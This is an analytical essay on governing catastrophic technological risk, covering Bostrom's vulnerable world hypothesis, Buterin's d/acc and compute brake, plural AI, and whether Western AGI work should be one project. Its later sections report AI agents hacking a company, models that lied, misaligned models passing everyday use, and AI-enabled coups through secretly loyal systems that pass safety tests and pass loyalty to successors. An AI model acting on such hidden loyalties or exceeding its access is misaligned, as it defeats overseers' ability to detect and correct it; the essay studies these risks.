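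The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the chance is high. He says in his blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that he has not seen a data series showing that small groups can do increasing damage with guns, germs, hacking or anything else. He also worries that planning around extreme cases produces bad policy, as lawyers say it produces bad law. The lack of such a trend is good evidence against the claim that the world is steadily becoming more vulnerable. It is weaker evidence against a black ball that arrives suddenly, since easy nukes would not have shown up in earlier data on bombings. But the probability of a sudden black ball then rests on judgement alone, which is a poor basis for such a drastic step.

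In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Milan Ćirković objects that Bostrom treats invention as random. He argues that technologies build on one another, so researchers could map which ones lead where, find the black balls in advance and leave them in the urn. He compares this to a mechanic finding a fault without monitoring every part of the car. He acknowledges that critics will call such a map impossibly complex, and replies that experts have wrongly declared many technologies impossible.

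A map would help, but some authority would still have to stop every laboratory in the world from following a dangerous branch, which is the same global coordination problem. People looking for a weapon could also use the map. Bostrom notes that risk assessment can itself spread dangerous information.

### Permanent tyranny

The most serious objection is that the authority might become a tyranny that nobody can remove. The economist Bryan Caplan made a version of this argument before Bostrom's paper, in *The Totalitarian Threat*, a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom and Ćirković edited. Caplan starts from the twentieth century, when totalitarian governments killed over 100 million civilians. He argues that only a small part of this brutality was necessary for keeping power, and that most of it served to turn ordinary people into willing servants of their rulers.

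In extracts he posted on Econlib (2005), Caplan writes that the best thing about totalitarian regimes is that the main ones did not last long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its people after Stalin died, and China let people live fairly normal lives again after Mao. He sees succession as the weak point, since a new leader may not share the old one's fanaticism. He then asks whether totalitarianism is short-lived by nature or merely has been so far, and singles out world government as a great political danger. In another passage, quoted on Econlib (2008), he gives a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and then last at least a thousand more. He warns that people who turn to world government to prevent global catastrophes could make something worse more likely.

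Caplan calls the 5% a guess, and the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours puts the risk much lower in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*. Caplan's reasoning about permanence is more useful than his number. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists war, resistance and failed succession as the usual ways totalitarian states have ended. A global authority would have no foreign enemy to defeat it, and a panopticon is well suited to finding resistance early, which leaves failed succession, and that may not be enough to end the regime.

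Bostrom accepts much of this. He writes that if a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, it could be "game over for political progress", because the rulers might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He gives three replies:

- Designers could require several independent parties to approve each use of the system, and show each decision-maker only what they need.
- A careful project begun in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one begun in a panic.
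- Some added risk of tyranny might be worth accepting in return for protection from mass destruction.

Requiring approval from several parties rebalances power within a centralised system, but it works only if the parties are independent, and a world authority might appoint or pay all of them. The argument for building such a system in calm times assumes that some government would otherwise build one in a crisis. That is plausible for one country after a terrible attack, but much less plausible for the whole world. Bostrom himself warns that even a well-run system might inspire others that lack its democratic safeguards.

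### Error, capture and legitimacy

The authority would also make mistakes. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be at least 8,200 people today. A monitoring system that caught 99.9% of them and wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else would miss about eight people and flag 8.2 million innocent ones, a thousand for each real suspect. Officers could clear most of the innocent, but the misses are harder to fix. The world might survive eight people who can each destroy a city, but not eight who can each release a pathogen that kills billions, so even an extremely intrusive system could fail at its main job.

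Capture of the policing system could create a new vulnerability, because automated police would not refuse a ruler's orders. In a footnote, Bostrom considers leaders who could kill much of their own population because AI police suppress revolt and robots do the work. He expects that in many such cases the leaders would also have less reason to kill, since their power would be secure and there would be plenty of wealth to share. This is only partly reassuring, because the regimes Caplan describes killed far more people than they needed to.

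Ćirković adds that surveillance might enlarge the apocalyptic residual. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade the Earth after Red Guards kill her father. Repression would radicalise some people, and their threats would justify more surveillance, continuing the cycle. The mechanism is plausible, but a novel is not evidence of how often it happens. Helbing (2013), in *Qualified Trust, not Surveillance, is the Basis of a Stable Society*, makes the related claim that societies based on surveillance and punishment cannot last. If he is right, tyranny may be less permanent than Caplan fears, but the protection surveillance provides would not last either.

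Another question is who would have the right to run such an authority. Sears (2020), in *Existential Security*, wants security policy to put the survival of humanity first. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, reply that someone has to decide what humanity's interests are, and that a "global security elite" might pass off its own interests as everyone's. They cite Bostrom's paper as the most dramatic example of where this thinking can lead. Cremer and Kemp, in *Democratising Risk*, argue that scholars of extreme risks should state their moral assumptions openly and make their judgements more democratic. The Soviet Union made a similar complaint about an American majority under the Baruch Plan.

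Ćirković thinks Hobson and Corry misread Bostrom, because Bostrom's measures grow more severe only as the threat does. That is true of most of the paper, but not of its argument about timing. If governments must build the system before they know the threat, they cannot match the system to it. Bostrom also says that, as far as his hypothesis is concerned, one dominant superpower could impose the solution on everyone else. A government or company with a large enough lead in AI might try to reach that position. Bostrom's argument therefore explains what the authority is for, but does not require the consent of the people it polices.

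### Comparing the two risks

Suppose, using invented rates, that without the authority the world has a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year. The authority eliminates that risk but has a 0.05% chance each year of becoming a tyranny. Over a century, the chance of catastrophe without the authority is 9.5% and the chance of tyranny with it is 4.9%, so the authority looks like the better choice.

But the verdict also depends on how long each loss lasts. The table shows the expected number of bad years over the next thousand, assuming that a year of tyranny is as bad as a year after a catastrophe. A "recoverable" loss lasts 50 years on average.

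| Catastrophe | Tyranny | Bad years without the authority | Bad years with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent | Permanent | 368 | 213 |
| Permanent | Recoverable | 368 | 23 |
| Recoverable | Recoverable | 45 | 23 |
| Recoverable | Permanent | 45 | 213 |

The authority does better in every case except the one where the world can recover from the catastrophe but not from the tyranny. In that case it does almost five times worse, even though tyranny is only half as likely as catastrophe each year. The authority would break even if the yearly chance of tyranny were about 0.009%, roughly an eleventh of the chance of catastrophe.

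Caplan's 5% risk over a thousand years is about 0.005% a year, which would pass this test. But his figure averages over futures with and without a world government, and he thinks a world government raises the risk. If a global authority doubled the annual risk, that would be enough to fail the test.

Making a tyranny removable helps more here than making it less likely. Halving the yearly chance of a permanent tyranny cuts the expected bad years from 213 to 115, while making the tyranny removable cuts them to 23. An authority would therefore be much easier to justify if several states could shut it down or if its powers expired without fresh consent, though such limits might stop it from acting quickly enough.

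The comparison is unfair to the victims of a catastrophe, who would still be dead even if civilisation recovered. But it does show a tension in Bostrom's threshold. Counting the death of 15% of humanity as devastation makes his hypothesis more likely to be true, but it also makes a remedy that might be irreversible harder to justify, because the world could probably recover from many disasters of that size. The case for global policing is much stronger for a technology that could kill everyone.

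## Buterin's case for defence and diffusion

Bostrom asks who could stop people from using an easy weapon of mass destruction. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, would rather make such weapons less effective, so that nobody needs the power to stop everyone. In November 2023 he named this programme d/acc. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential (in Bostrom's sense of favouring protective technologies).

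Buterin has since extended the idea twice. In *d/acc* (2025), he added rules on legal liability and an emergency brake on computing hardware. In *Balance of Power*, published on 30 December 2025, he argued that societies should force technology to spread. The physicist Michael Nielsen wrote in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023) that the original essay combines many ideas people often think are in tension, and Buterin's later additions sharpen those tensions.

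### Making defence cheap

Buterin's main political claim is that a society needs less central authority when defence is easy. His examples are Switzerland and Zomia (the highlands of South-East Asia), where mountains helped communities govern themselves. Self-government fared badly on the open Eurasian steppe, where attack was easy. Where attackers have the advantage, he expects constant fighting until the strongest party rules, or until someone offers protection and then never gives up power.

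The geographic evidence is weak, since Denmark is flat but democratic, and mountains have sheltered many warlords. A better argument is that specific defences can replace specific kinds of coercion, as in these examples from the four areas Buterin covers.

| Area | Technologies he favours | What they could make less necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Air filtering, cheap tests, vaccines that ordinary medical facilities can make | Lockdowns and mandates |
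| Cybersecurity | Secure chips, isolated software, privacy-preserving proofs of identity | Monitoring users and pursuing every hacker |
| Information | Community Notes, prediction markets | Censorship |
| Physical resilience | Solar power, batteries, satellite internet | Reliance on one grid or a long supply chain |

He distinguishes cybersecurity from information defence by how easily reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. Everyone can agree that someone who empties a stranger's bank account is a thief, but people disagree about which posts are misleading. Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, therefore favours notes that users from across the political spectrum approve, so a large faction cannot get its notes shown by numbers alone.

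The identity proofs rely on a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone prove a statement without revealing anything else. A person could prove that they hold a valid passport and have not already registered, without revealing who they are. A website could then block fake accounts without keeping a list of its users' names.

In his biology example, Buterin imagines a new virus appearing in 2042. Scientists publish its genetic sequence, and people update their pocket air testers to detect it. Ventilation and filters have already cut transmission. About 60% of people wear a mask when the tester finds the virus and stay at home if they test positive, which is enough for each case to cause fewer than one new case on average. The outbreak ends within two months without anyone forcing people to do anything.

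It is unclear who would pay for all this. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, describes the general problem as how to supply enough safety when technology gives people more power to do both good and harm. Companies tend to underinvest in protections such as clean air, which also benefit people who did not pay for them. Buterin adds that avoiding central points of control rules out many of the usual ways to make money. He has helped design schemes in which many people's small choices determine how a shared fund is spent, but admits that one of them, quadratic funding, tends to become a popularity contest in which unglamorous work gets nothing.

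### Balance is not the same as speed

Buterin's programme resembles effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that wants nearly all technological progress to go faster. Buterin shares the movement's enthusiasm for growth and its impatience with slow drug approvals, but he also cares whether a technology favours attackers or defenders, and whether it strengthens people who are already powerful. He debated Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who helped start e/acc under the pseudonym Beff Jezos, in 2026.

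Speed and balance can conflict. A company that built so quickly that it pulled years ahead of everyone else would please someone who only wanted speed but alarm someone who wanted balance. Buterin is also uneasy about e/acc's enthusiasm for military technology, because it seems to require believing that the dominant military power will reliably be on the right side, now and in future.

Buterin also objects to spreading technology widely while ignoring defence. This might prevent a dictatorship by one group, but it leaves a constant risk of catastrophe, and frightened people may then accept permanent rule by whoever offers to protect them. He rejects central control in the name of safety too, because the central authority can itself cause the danger. He cites the unproven possibility that government-funded virus research caused Covid. A better example, which he also cites, is the World Health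 Organization's slowness to accept that the disease was airborne.

### Big government, big business and big mob

In *Balance of Power*, Buterin thinks people want the progress that large organisations bring but fear three kinds of concentrated power. Big government can coerce people, so he wants it to enforce common rules without pursuing goals of its own. Big business pursues profit, and its interests diverge further from everyone else's as it grows. Big mob forms when many independent civil society groups merge into a single movement with one leader and an enemy to hate.

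Larger firms have more reason to lobby because they gain more from changing the rules. Suppose a new law would raise every firm's profits by 1%, and lobbying for it costs $20 million. A firm that makes $1 billion in profit would gain only $10 million and wouldn't lobby alone, while a firm that makes $10 billion would gain $100 million and would lobby. Ten smaller firms could split the cost, but each would prefer the others to pay.

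Buterin wants balance within each of the three groups and between them. For example, companies compete with one another, governments regulate them, and journalists watch both. He regrets that some technology executives who used to keep their distance from the American government now try to steer it, because this merges two powers that should check each other.

Buterin attributes the growing danger to economies of scale. If one organisation has twice another's resources and can make slightly more than twice the progress, it might have 2.02 times the other's resources a year later. Suppose each organisation's resources next year are proportional to this year's raised to a fixed power, chosen to match that increase. The ratio would then take about 49 years to go from 2 to 4, and another 49 to go from 4 to 16. If the ratio instead rose from 2 to 2.2 in the first year, each of those stages would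 take a little over five years. The concern is therefore much more urgent if AI substantially increases the advantage of scale.

Two things used to hold the leaders back. Large organisations were inefficient because of distance, internal conflict and the difficulty of coordinating people. Knowledge also leaked out as workers changed jobs, poorer countries copied richer ones and engineers took products apart. Buterin thinks automation weakens the first limit by letting a small staff run a global operation. He thinks proprietary technology weakens the second because customers can use an online service anywhere without being able to inspect or change it. Ideas may therefore spread faster than before while control spreads less. Rapid technological progress then increases any advantage the leaders still have.

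This seems a fair description of software and AI services, but it is less clearly true of the economy as a whole, since big organisations still make expensive mistakes and staff still leave to found rivals. The small leads AI laboratories have over one another suggest that a lot of know-how still spreads in AI too.

### Forcing technology to spread

Buterin's remedy is to restore diffusion deliberately. He points to the European Union's requirement that devices use the USB-C charging port, China's rules that made foreign firms share technology, and copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes software built on shared code to share their own version too. He also supports banning the clauses that stop employees from joining a competitor. (A court struck down the American federal ban in 2024 before it took effect.)

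He suggests going further with a tax on how proprietary a product is, modelled on the European Union's charge on imports made with high carbon emissions. If the maximum tax were 10% and the government scored a $1,000 device as 80% proprietary, the tax would be $80. The maker could cut the score to 30%, and the tax to $30, by publishing the specifications that rivals need to make compatible parts. Sharing everything would cut the tax to zero. The tax would apply to domestic and foreign products alike, so a firm could not avoid it by moving its factory abroad.

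In this example the maker will publish the specifications only if secrecy earns it less than $50 per device. Firms would therefore release their least valuable secrets first and keep the most valuable ones. A company with a decisive lead in AI might pay the full rate. Governments could raise the rate, but somebody would still have to measure how proprietary every product is, and firms would lobby over the formula.

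Adversarial interoperability relies less on the state. The writer Cory Doctorow uses the term for making a product that works with an existing one without the original maker's permission, such as cheap ink cartridges for someone else's printer. Buterin is especially interested in applying this to social networks, where ordinary competition works poorly because anyone who leaves a network loses the people on it. A user would log in to their existing account through an independent app, which would fetch their friends' posts, sort them by a rule the user had chosen, hide whatever the user didn't want to see and send the user's own posts back to the network. The user would keep their friends while avoiding the company's feed and probably its advertising.

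The network could change its software to break the app, or sue the app's maker, so adversarial interoperability still needs courts or legislators to protect it. It also raises a privacy problem, because the app's maker might see posts that a user's friends meant only for the original network.

Independent apps would do less to disperse control over AI than over social networks. An app can offer a better way to use a laboratory's model, but the laboratory still owns the model and can cut the app off. Such apps therefore disperse a little control over access and none over development. Mandatory diffusion could disperse control over development, but it would itself depend on concentrated power, because a government would have to be strong enough to make the laboratories comply.

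Buterin recognises that holders of power may be useful, but he wants every project to have a "decentralisation model" alongside its business model, explaining how it will avoid becoming a centre of control. His example is Lido, which pools its customers' Ethereum deposits. These deposits, called stakes, give holders a role in confirming transactions. Lido manages about 24% of all staked Ethereum, but dozens of separate operators run it and depositors can veto its decisions. Buterin thinks this makes it much less worrying than a single company with the same share, although he still does not want it to control everything.

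### The emergency brake

The criticism that Buterin found most compelling came from people worried about AI safety. They argued that there would be no time to build the defences, because better vaccines and secure software might take decades, while artificial general intelligence (AGI) might take three years and superintelligence another three. Buterin responded by considering what regulation he would support if AI were very risky and perhaps five years away.

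Buterin's first choice is liability. Users would pay for the harm they cause with AI, which would encourage them to buy systems that follow instructions closely. The companies that develop or host AI would bear some liability because many users could not pay for a disaster. He also suggests making people liable when an AI takes over their equipment to do catastrophic harm, so a laboratory would have a strong reason to secure its DNA-making machines. But liability works poorly when the damage exceeds any defendant's wealth, and Buterin concedes that it does not solve the problem of armed forces, which he considers the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

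If liability were not enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years. Manufacturers would put a secure chip in industrial AI hardware but not in consumer devices. The hardware would keep running only if three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, each provided a digital signature every week. The same signatures would work for every machine, so the bodies could not keep one country's data centres running while shutting down another's.

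In one sense this clearly contradicts a programme of decentralisation, since three bodies would hold an off switch for most of the world's AI. But they would have no say in who builds AI, what people use it for or who gets an exemption, so the switch would be much less useful to a would-be ruler than a licensing agency or Bostrom's surveillance system. Equal treatment also fits the views of Buterin's social media followers. In each of nine small polls he ran in 2023, a majority preferred delaying advanced AI by a decade to letting one group monopolise it.

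Because all three bodies must sign, any one of them could still stop everything, or threaten to do so in return for concessions. Suppose each body has a 1% chance per year of refusing to sign for a bad reason, and a 20% chance of wrongly continuing to sign in a real emergency. If they act independently, the chance of a mistaken shutdown is about 3% a year, and the chance of missing an emergency is 0.8%. Requiring just two signatures would cut mistaken shutdowns to about 0.03% a year, but raise the chance of missing an emergency to 10.4%. Buterin's three-signature rule makes sense if a missed emergency is far worse than an unnecessary pause, but that will become less obvious as hospitals and power grids come to depend on AI.

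Enforcement is harder. Existing chips would lack the lock, and a government could secretly order new ones without it. Buterin proposes random inspections, but somebody would need to act on any violations they found. Coinlive reports that one critic called the pause naive without military enforcement. Buterin agreed that it would be daunting, but replied that almost every proposal for dealing with strong AI is difficult. This is true, but the difficulty matters more for a measure that needs nearly every major power to take part.

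Buterin calls both liability and the brake temporary stopgaps. He expects that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do today. That may be too fast, because fitting the work of 100,000 chips onto one in five years would require efficiency to improve tenfold every year, and better chips alone have never come close to that. If progress is slower, the brake would work for longer, but it still only helps if people use the delay to build defences. Buterin is optimistic that they would, claiming that a year of wartime effort can be worth a hundred years of complacency.

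A temporary brake is therefore consistent with d/acc if its powers end, but the design does not guarantee that they will. Although each pause is meant to last a year or two, the chips would still need signatures afterwards, and the three bodies could again refuse to give them.

### Naam's plural AI

Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, is less worried than Buterin about AI itself. In the interview *Plural AI*, Naam (2026) argues that giving many people access to many AI models is safer than keeping a few models under tight control. Naam, who was born under a dictatorship in Egypt and moved to the United States at the age of three, considers concentrated power the greatest risk.

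Naam compares AI to the printing press and the internet, and rejects the comparison with nuclear weapons. He quotes Pope Alexander VI, who warned in 1501 that presses could spread serious evils and that the Church therefore needed full control of them. Naam thinks the Pope was right to be afraid, but that the danger was to the Church itself. Martin Luther later used the press to break the Church's monopoly.

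Buterin argues on practical grounds that defenders need good AI to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. He expects software defence to win in the long run but attacks to get worse first, because attackers adapt faster than defenders can install protections. He says that competition between several companies with private models would already be much safer than a monopoly, and that published models would add further competition. He would also like developers to use each other's AIs to check their own.

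Naam presents the choice more starkly in *Two AI futures to choose from*. One future has a single superintelligence, built by trustworthy people who happened to get there first. The other has a multitude of models that almost everyone can use. The contrast makes pluralism look better than it should, because few people would choose to rely on the luck that the first future requires. Many advocates of tighter control want something in between, such as several laboratories under a regulator, and Naam's own ranking of private competition above monopoly shows that intermediate options exist.

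Asked what evidence would change his mind, Naam said he would reconsider if he believed "an AI model by itself could pose a material extinction risk". This is useful, but he did not say what observation would lead him to believe this. Because of the words "by itself", his condition also excludes the case Bostrom worries about most, in which a person uses a tool to kill billions. An AI that could guide a novice through making a pandemic virus would not meet Naam's condition, but it would be a strong reason to restrict access. The printing press is a poor guide to such an AI because a printed book cannot answer follow-up questions or carry out any of the steps.

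### Where defence and diffusion could fail

Vaccines take longer to distribute than software fixes, which can reach millions of computers within hours, because they have to be given to each person. Buterin hopes people could have access to vaccines within a month of an outbreak starting, but cases that doubled every three days would grow about a thousandfold in that time. Engineered viruses are also hard to trace, so liability and fear of retaliation would do little to deter an attacker.

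Whether filters and changes in behaviour could stop the outbreak Buterin imagines in 2042 depends on how contagious the virus is. Suppose each case would normally cause three more, filters halve that, and 60% of people cut the spread they cause by 70%. Each case then leads to about 0.9 more, and the outbreak shrinks. If each case would normally cause ten more, the same measures leave nearly three, and the outbreak grows quickly. Filters would have to cut transmission by about 83% to stop it, assuming people's behaviour stayed the same.

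Buterin's best reply is that filters work against both natural and artificial germs, and nobody needs to identify the attacker before turning them on. They would be worth having even if they failed against the worst case. This supports adding defence to controls on dangerous biology, but it does not show that defence can replace those controls. Buterin's favourite successes, such as the recovery of the ozone layer and cleaner city air, also gave people years to notice the problem and fix it, which an engineered pandemic might not do.

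Once thousands of people have copied a dangerous design, no government can recall it. Waiting to publish therefore has some value whenever the danger is uncertain, because a developer who waits can still publish later.

Concentrated power may be irreversible too, as Caplan's argument about totalitarianism suggests, and a company that keeps its best technology private might use the delay to entrench itself. Waiting is therefore safest when the delay is short and outsiders can see what the holder is doing. Buterin's defensive programme suits this approach because societies could spread vaccines and secure software first, but his tax on proprietary products suits it poorly. Without exemptions, the tax would reward a company for publishing weapon instructions just as it would for publishing a vaccine recipe, and whoever granted them would hold some of the central authority Buterin wants to avoid.

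Many competing holders of a technology might race, cutting corners to get ahead. Mandatory diffusion could reduce this pressure by making a lead less valuable. If an exclusive lead is worth $10 billion a year and lasts five years, winning is worth $50 billion. If the winner must share the technology after one year, winning is worth only $10 billion. The smaller reward also reduces the incentive to invest, and the rule does little to discourage racing if a one-year lead is enough to dominate everyone permanently.

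Buterin is more doubtful than Naam that competing AIs would stay balanced. In 2023 he wrote that people had worked hard to stop any one program from running most of Ethereum's network. The share run by the leading program, Prysm, fell from above 70% to below 45% only because of that effort. He feared that the strongest AI might improve itself and pull ahead before anyone could respond. Having AIs check one another, as Naam proposes, might help catch this early, provided that models trained in similar ways don't share the same faults.

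Buterin's long-run answer is to join people more closely to AI so that humans improve along with it. This would start with tools that keep a person involved at every step and move on to brain–computer interfaces. The tools already exist, but the interfaces would have to develop very quickly to keep up with AI systems.

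## One Western AGI project or several

Naam wants many AI developers, but some Americans have proposed a single national effort to build AGI, like the Manhattan Project that built the atomic bomb. AGI is an AI system at least as capable as skilled people at nearly all cognitive work. Supporters hope a single project would beat China to AGI, prevent theft of the technology and stop American companies racing each other. The main objection is that whoever ran it might become too powerful to remove.

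### Proposals for a national project

The best-known official proposal is in the *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The first of its 32 recommendations, as MeriTalk reported, was to fund a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission wanted the executive branch to sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon to give those companies' orders for supplies priority over other customers' orders.

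The commissioners mainly hoped to gain from being first. One of them, Jacob Helberg, argued that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. Another, Michael Kuiken, also stressed the advantage of moving first when he spoke to Axios (2025). The evidence that China was in the same race was thin. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the commission as calling the two countries "neck and neck", with the leader depending on the technology. That comparison covers many technologies and does not show that China had a national programme to build AGI.

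Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a fuller case a few months earlier in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected the American government to be running some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, perhaps as a joint venture with the laboratories and cloud companies. He thought private laboratories could not protect their models from Chinese spies, and that something as powerful as superintelligence should be under a military chain of command. He also wanted a comfortable lead over China so that the project could slow down when the work became most dangerous.

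The closest thing to a single AGI project that the United States has started is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI. CoinGeek's *US taps Japan for $1B AI supremacy mission* reports that the mission has been compared to the Manhattan Project and has a budget of $1 billion, half of it from Japan. This budget is about a fiftieth of what OpenAI alone has committed to computing for 2026. The mission brings together 17 national laboratories with companies and universities, but it does not merge the frontier AI laboratories.

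The commission's plan did not clearly require a merger either, since the government could have signed contracts with several competing companies. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, and this one does hide an important difference. The Manhattan Project mostly started from little, although it later absorbed a British effort. An American AGI project would start with several large companies already competing to build the technology, so the government would have to decide whether to combine them.

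### Racing between Western companies

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined that decision in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025), which they present as a rough note. It was published by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. They define centralising as either merging the existing Western projects or shutting down all but the leading one, so that only one does pre-training (the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of data). Having a regulator license several companies' training would not count. "Western" mostly means American, because they assume AGI will arrive too soon for anyone outside the United States and China to build it.

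Merging the Western AGI projects would remove the companies' incentive to neglect safety to beat each other. Hadshar and Davidson think it would probably reduce racing, but are unsure by how much. Teams inside one project can still compete, and regulation might restrain separate companies anyway. Competition can also improve safety, because companies look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to appear responsible and try to win customers who want reliable products.

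Consumer pressure looks less reliable than it did in 2024. In 2025, a critic pointed out in an online discussion of the note that several companies had released models that blatantly lied, and that many people, including himself, had switched to them because they were more capable. One of the note's authors agreed that this counted against relying on consumer pressure. Customers may still refuse an AI that might steal from them, but a misaligned model (one that pursues goals its developers did not intend) could behave well in everyday use and give them no warning.

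Events in 2026 offer better evidence that companies can at least talk about slowing down without merging. After OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face that July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier laboratories signed a letter calling on the industry to "pace the frontier". According to Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), the heads of several rival companies soon backed the idea, and the developers agreed at the White House to let outside evaluators work inside their laboratories. The column proposes that each developer also spend at least 75% of its computing power on serving users instead of improving its own models, with the same evaluators checking.

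A company that believes it is about to win may break these promises. The companies also asked for an antitrust exemption so they could coordinate, which Townhall considers dubious. Such an exemption might reduce racing, but it would also weaken the legal pressure that keeps the companies independent. Companies that jointly decide what to build could begin to resemble a single project.

Fist, Khan and co-authors at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, propose a more limited approach in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They would define in advance when automated AI research becomes dangerous, and encourage companies that reach that point to move resources from the riskiest research to safety or to spreading existing AI. They want to avoid any new regulatory apparatus that could concentrate power in a few companies. Their proposal supports the claim that governments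 have options short of merging AGI projects, although Fist and colleagues are unsure that the benefits of slowing down would outweigh the downsides.

### Racing with China

Merging Western AGI projects might speed up American development by pooling chips, but this could reduce racing with China, because a country with a larger lead has more room to pause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that America would reach AGI in 36 months and China in 42. America could then use six months for safety work before China catches up. If pooling chips brought the American date forward to 30 months, America would have twelve months.

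But China might respond by merging its own projects. Stalin's crash programme of August 1945 is a precedent. If merging brought China's date forward to 33 months, the American lead would fall to three months, and both countries would have less time to prepare. China might also try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made.

A single project might not be faster. It would probably be more bureaucratic, and it would try fewer ideas because it would have fewer independent teams. Even with a larger lead, a government that had justified the project as necessary to beat China might find it politically hard to pause. The benefit of a larger lead also depends on each side knowing how large it is, since a government that wrongly thinks it is behind will still rush.

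Hadshar and Davidson say the direction of the overall effect is unclear, but their best guess is that racing would intensify, mainly because they expect China to react. They would change their minds if China lacked the computing power to compete or if the American merger went unusually smoothly. The commission's plan seems especially likely to provoke a reaction because its stated aim is to race. A less public merger might provoke less of one, but a government could hardly hide that several of its best-known companies had closed their main projects.

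### Keeping the weights secure

A single project would have fewer security systems to protect, more money to protect them with and better access to government expertise. It would also be the most valuable target in the world, so attacks might be more serious and come earlier, before its defences were ready. If it grew much larger than the separate companies combined, it could have more staff and buildings to guard than they did.

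One reader objected that several projects are only as secure as the weakest of them. Suppose each of five companies has an independent 10% chance per year of losing its weights to a foreign government. The chance that at least one does is 41%, so a single project could have a 40% chance of theft, four times that of each company, and still be slightly safer overall. If the government improved security enough to cut each company's risk to 2%, the combined chance would fall to 9.6%, and a single project under heavier attack might not be any safer. The comparison also somewhat overstates the danger of having five companies, because the thief might steal a weaker model from the least careful one, while a single project would lose the best model.

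Hadshar and Davidson think a single project's weights would probably be harder to steal, but they do not know whether this would outweigh the stronger motive to steal them. They expect a single project to help more against ordinary thieves than against China, which has the resources for a very serious attack and the strongest reason to attempt one. They also see no reason in principle why the American government couldn't secure several companies, though they say they are not experts. The assumption that it could is one of those most worth testing, because their case for several projects is much weaker if it is false.

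### Concentration of power

Merging the Western AGI projects would concentrate power in three ways. The merged project would have all the separate companies' resources, and fewer outsiders would have the skill and incentive to expose wrongdoing. It would have less reason to sell its best systems widely and cheaply, so the rest of the world would fall further behind it. It would also be closer to the government. A president has limited time and attention, and could direct one project much more closely than five.

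Hadshar and Davidson are fairly confident about the direction of this effect but not its size. Merging would add less if one company would have come to dominate anyway. A well-designed project could also let many companies sell its models, publish its risk assessments and accept a ban on lobbying or buying media companies. But without competitors, the project would not need to sell good products to survive, so it could go back on a promise to sell them. Hadshar and Davidson have not seen a convincing account of what would stop a project from ignoring such limits once it had enormous power.

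They do identify one case where merging would disperse power. If several fast American companies would have put the United States far enough ahead to dominate the world, a slow merged project might let China keep up. This needs several unlikely things to happen together, and the authors give it little weight.

They think the effect of centralising is very unclear, but probably bad on balance because it concentrates power. They also think the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. That is plausible, but it does not help much in choosing between one project and several. A government competent enough to run one project well could probably also regulate several well, and an incompetent one might fail at both.

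### Is a single project inevitable?

Some people support a single project early because they think one is coming anyway and want it to be carefully designed. Rising costs are one reason to expect a single project. If training a leading model costs $100 billion and the whole market is worth $250 billion, two companies that split the market could each cover the cost, but three could not. Rising costs therefore limit the number of projects, though not necessarily to one. Competition would also lower prices and shrink the market, so the number might be smaller than this calculation suggests.

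Another reason is Cotra's worry that automated research could carry one company far ahead of the rest. Hadshar and Davidson take this seriously, but think governments could prevent it. They suggest, among other things, making the leader sell rivals the weights of any model that took a tenth or less of the effective computing (computing adjusted for better algorithms) used for its best one. Buyers would be about a year behind if the leader's effective computing grew tenfold each year, but only a month behind if automated research made it grow tenfold each month. The rule therefore limits the gap in capability even when progress accelerates, unlike a rule based on fixed dates.

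Like Cotra's rule on sales, it would give more actors dangerous capabilities. It would also have to be in force before the leader became too powerful to compel.

### How a small group could seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, describes how a few people, or even one, could use advanced AI to take over a country. It sets out three ways AI could free plotters from their dependence on soldiers and officials, even in an established democracy.

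A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey only that leader, even when an order is illegal. The government could do this openly by presenting it as an efficient way to modernise.

The head of an AI project could train its systems to be secretly loyal to him or her. For example, military robots might pass every safety test and obey the army for years, then help the leader seize power. Once AI does most AI research, a secretly loyal system could also pass its loyalty on to its successors, and there would be few people involved to notice.

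Officials or executives could keep the most capable AI systems to themselves and use them to plan strategy, hack computers, persuade the public and design weapons. They would have the equivalent of a huge expert staff that never leaked their plans. They might not plan a coup at first, but they could gradually gain enough power to carry one out easily.

| Route | With one project | With several projects |
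|---|---|---|
| Loyal AI staff | The leader must win over one supplier | The leader still needs only one willing supplier, unless the law requires more |
| Hidden loyalties | Few outside experts could find them | Rivals can test each other's products, but may rush their own checks |
| Exclusive access | The project can keep its best systems to itself | Companies must sell good systems to keep up, unless one is far ahead |

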